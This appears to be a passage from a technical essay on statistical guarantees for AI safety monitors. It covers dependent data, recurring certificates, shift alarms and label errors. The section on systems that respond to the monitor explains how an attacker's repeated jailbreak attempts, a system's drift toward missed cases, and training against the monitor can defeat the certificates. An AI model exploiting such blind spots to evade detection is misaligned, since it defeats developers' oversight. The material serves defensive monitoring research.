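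*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives an example of one cause affecting a whole run. A simulated aircraft taxied down a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The network had been trained on images taken on clear mornings. Twenty seconds into each of the 20 runs, it started to rain. The estimates deteriorated at once, and the aircraft left the runway every time. The images taken after the rain started are not independent tests of the network, because the same rain degrades all of them.

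Sinha and colleagues therefore calibrate their monitor over whole trajectories, much as the earlier robot failure predictors treat each rollout as one case. They use conformal prediction, and the strength of their guarantee depends on the number of calibration runs but not on the size of the network. This suits an operator who expects new conditions and can do some trial runs in them, but the guarantee does not cover changes for which there were no trial runs.

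*Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) takes a more general approach and presents its results as the first PAC-Bayesian bounds for classifiers trained on dependent data. The name refers to graph colouring. The method represents each case as a point, joins two points if their cases depend on each other, and colours the points so that no two joined points share a colour. If all the cases within each colour are then independent, the ordinary theorem applies to each colour separately.

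A simple version for the 1,000 conversations gives the first steps one colour, the second steps another, and so on. Each of the ten colours then has 1,000 independent cases. Apply the kl form to each with δ/10 and average the ten inequalities. Because the binary kl is convex,

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(10 × 2√1000/δ) ) / 1000.

At an error rate of 2%, a divergence of 50 nats and δ = 0.05, the certificate is 10.9%. Treating all 10,000 steps as independent would have given 3.9%. For separate conversations, engineers can avoid colours by using the average error over each conversation as its loss, which gives 10.7%.

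Colouring is useful when dependent examples do not fall into separate groups. Suppose a judge compares answers in pairs, and the engineers label all 4,950 pairs from 100 independent answers. Two pairs are dependent if they share an answer. The colouring uses 99 colours with 50 pairs each, so the 4,950 labels count in the bound as only 50 independent ones.

These bounds treat weak dependence between two cases the same as strong dependence, as *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* acknowledges. Transcripts from two users who have read the same news story would count as dependent, just as two copies of the same transcript would. If one event affects all the transcripts in a month, they all count as dependent on each other, and the whole month counts as a single case.

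The problem is harder for agents, which take many steps and change the environment they later observe. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose combining probabilistic guarantees for separate layers of an agent's safety system. The open problems they list include estimating such bounds from non-i.i.d. records of agents' runs and developing guarantees that weaken gradually as conditions drift.

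### Certificates that engineers recompute every week

Suppose the company labels more transcripts every week and recomputes its certificate. Each certificate may fail with probability up to δ = 5%. If failures were independent and each had probability 5%, the probability of at least one in a year would be 93%.

A union bound over time, in the spirit of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, solves this problem. The certificate in week t uses δ/(t(t + 1)) instead of δ, and these shares never add up to more than δ, however many weeks follow. By week 52, this adds 7.9 nats to the numerator. For 10,000 transcripts, a divergence of 50 nats and 2% error, that raises the certificate from 3.9% to 4.1%.

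*A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) notes that most PAC-Bayesian bounds hold only at a fixed time, and gives a general method for deriving bounds that hold at all times at once. The core of the argument replaces Markov's inequality in the original proof. For a fixed monitor h and a number a > 0, define

M_t(h) = exp( a·t·(R(h) − r_t(h)) − t·a²/8 ),

where r_t(h) is the error on the first t cases. Each new case multiplies M_t(h) by a random factor whose mean is at most 1, which is the inequality behind Hoeffding's bound. M_t(h) is therefore a supermartingale, a quantity that does not increase on average given the past. Its average over the prior is a supermartingale too.

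Ville's inequality extends Markov's inequality to whole sequences. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Combining this with the change-of-measure inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors and all sample sizes t,

R(Q) ≤ r_t(Q) + a/8 + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (a·t).

The engineers must fix a in advance, but they can stop labelling whenever they like. Setting a = 0.206, which suits 10,000 transcripts and a divergence of 50 nats, gives a margin of 5.1 percentage points at that size. The same value gives 7.7 points at 5,000 transcripts and 3.2 at 40,000, compared with 7.3 and 2.6 for values of a chosen to suit those sizes.

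A bound that holds at all times does not protect against changing conditions. If the risk varies, the same proof gives a bound on the average risk over the cases so far. A monitor that had a risk of 2% for the first 9,000 transcripts and 20% for the last 1,000 has an average risk of 3.8%. A bound of 3.9% on that average would be correct, even though the monitor now errs on one transcript in five.

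Ville's inequality can improve the shift alarm, though. Farid and colleagues test new runs in batches and leave tests on a continuing stream of runs to future work. If the company repeated a batch test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week, it could expect two or three false alarms a year. Instead, the engineers can keep a score that starts at 1 and raise the alarm if it reaches 20. For each randomly chosen transcript that reviewers label, they multiply the score by 2 if the monitor was wrong and by 0.959 if it was right. While the risk is at most 3.9%, the score does not grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The score reaches 20 after about 94 labels on average if the risk is 10% from the start, and after about 190 if it is 7.8%. A long period with few errors lowers the score and delays a later alarm, so the engineers would have to restart the score occasionally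 and divide the 5% among the restarts.

### Systems that respond to the monitor

The PAC-Bayesian theorem requires a distribution fixed before the sample is drawn. If the monitored system or its users change in response to the monitor, the new distribution depends on the monitor, and the theorem no longer applies. This is worse than an ordinary shift because a system that benefits from undetected behaviour will tend to move towards the cases that the monitor gets wrong. An ordinary shift may or may not affect those cases.

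In the extreme case, the monitor is wrong on every case in a set A that had a probability of 3.9% when the sample was drawn, and the system learns to produce only cases in A, so the risk rises to 100%. The certificate was correct for the old distribution, and a held-out test would have failed in the same way.

Including jailbreak attempts in the certified sample does not solve this problem. Those attacks were written before the monitor was finished, and an attacker who can try requests against it will keep the ones that get through.

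Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee. Suppose a monitor's certified and actual missed-detection rates are both 5%, and an attacker sends different versions of a request until one passes. If each version independently had a 5% chance of passing, the attacker would have a 64% chance of success within 20 attempts and a 90% chance within 45. An attacker who learns from rejected attempts would need fewer.

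Training against the monitor can have a similar effect. Suppose 1% of an assistant's answers are unsafe and the monitor catches 95% of those. If developers penalise flagged answers until they disappear, and nothing else changes, unsafe answers fall to about 0.05% of the total, but the monitor misses every one that remains. If the training instead replaces each flagged answer with an unsafe answer that the monitor misses, unsafe answers stay at 1%. The monitor stops finding unsafe answers in both cases, so developers cannot tell from the number of alarms which has happened.

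If the system changes only in discrete updates, the engineers can freeze each version, draw and label a new sample, and test the monitor again. The distribution is then fixed again, and the guarantee covers that version. This does not work when users adapt continuously, because the distribution keeps changing.

A guarantee against every possible response would have to hold in the worst case, not just on average. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) argue that safety claims for guardrail classifiers rest only on red-teaming, in which testers try to break the system but cannot rule out attacks they did not try. They instead collect a classifier's internal activations on 10,000 toxic texts and enclose them in a multidimensional box. The classifier's last layer computes a weighted sum of the activations, so the lowest score in the box is at one corner, and a short formula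 finds that corner exactly. If that score is above the alarm threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

None of the boxes passed this test for any of the three classifiers that Kezins and colleagues had trained, which were based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. These failures do not show that successful attacks exist, because the worst corner combines the least favourable value of every activation, and there may be no text that produces that combination. They could not turn the corners back into texts. Passing the test would not have been conclusive either, because the result would cover only texts inside the box. For the Llama classifier, a single box contained 23% of the held-out toxic texts.

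They also fitted Gaussian distributions to the activations and computed the probability that a draw from them exceeds the threshold. This is less strict than the test on boxes, but it again gives an average over a fixed distribution, so it does not bound the success of an attacker who adapts.

### Wrong labels

A certificate bounds the rate at which the monitor disagrees with the labels. This rate equals the true risk only if the labels are right. Lamb and colleagues assume that their benchmarks' labels are correct.

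Suppose 5% of the labels in the company's distribution are wrong and the certificate is 3.9%. Whenever the monitor's verdict is wrong, either it disagrees with the label or the label itself is wrong, so the true risk is at most 3.9% + 5% = 8.9%. The true risk is also at least 1.1%, because the monitor disagrees with the labels on at most 3.9% of cases and therefore agrees with a wrong label on at least 5% − 3.9% = 1.1% of them.

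The true risk therefore lies between 1.1% and 8.9%, depending on the kind of label errors. Reviewers may consistently misjudge one kind of request that makes up 5% of the traffic. A monitor that learns their mistake gets a low certified risk bound but is wrong on all those requests. A held-out test set labelled by the same reviewers would contain the same mistake.

Random slips have a different effect. If each label is wrong with probability 5%, independently of the transcript and the monitor, then

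disagreement with the labels = 5% + 0.9 × true risk.

If 5% of the labels were flipped at random, even a perfect monitor would disagree with 5% of them, so a certificate of 3.9% could be correct only if the label errors were not random. With random errors, a certificate of 17% would imply a true risk of at most 13.3%, so the certificate would be too pessimistic.

Wrong labels do more damage to the separate certificates for missed detections when unsafe cases are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are unsafe and reviewers mislabel 5% of transcripts at random. They would label about 95 of the unsafe transcripts and 495 of the safe ones as unsafe. Only about 16% of the transcripts labelled unsafe would really be unsafe, so a perfect monitor would appear to miss the other 84%.

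Sometimes there is no single correct label. Bensalem and colleagues describe images that different people label differently, which leave every classifier with some error that better data collection can reduce but more training cannot. If four in five reviewers would call an answer unsafe, even the best verdict disagrees with a randomly chosen reviewer 20% of the time. For the company, better data collection could mean clearer guidelines or a majority vote among several reviewers.

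Engineers can also ask experts to check a random sample of the labels. If the experts find 25 errors among 500 labels, the exact 95% upper bound on the label error rate is 6.9%. Adding this to the 3.9% certificate gives a bound of 10.8% on the true risk, with a failure probability of at most 10%. If the 500 transcripts were not used in training, the engineers can instead compare the monitor directly with the experts' verdicts. If the monitor makes 10 errors in 500, the bound is 3.4% and does not depend on the original labels.
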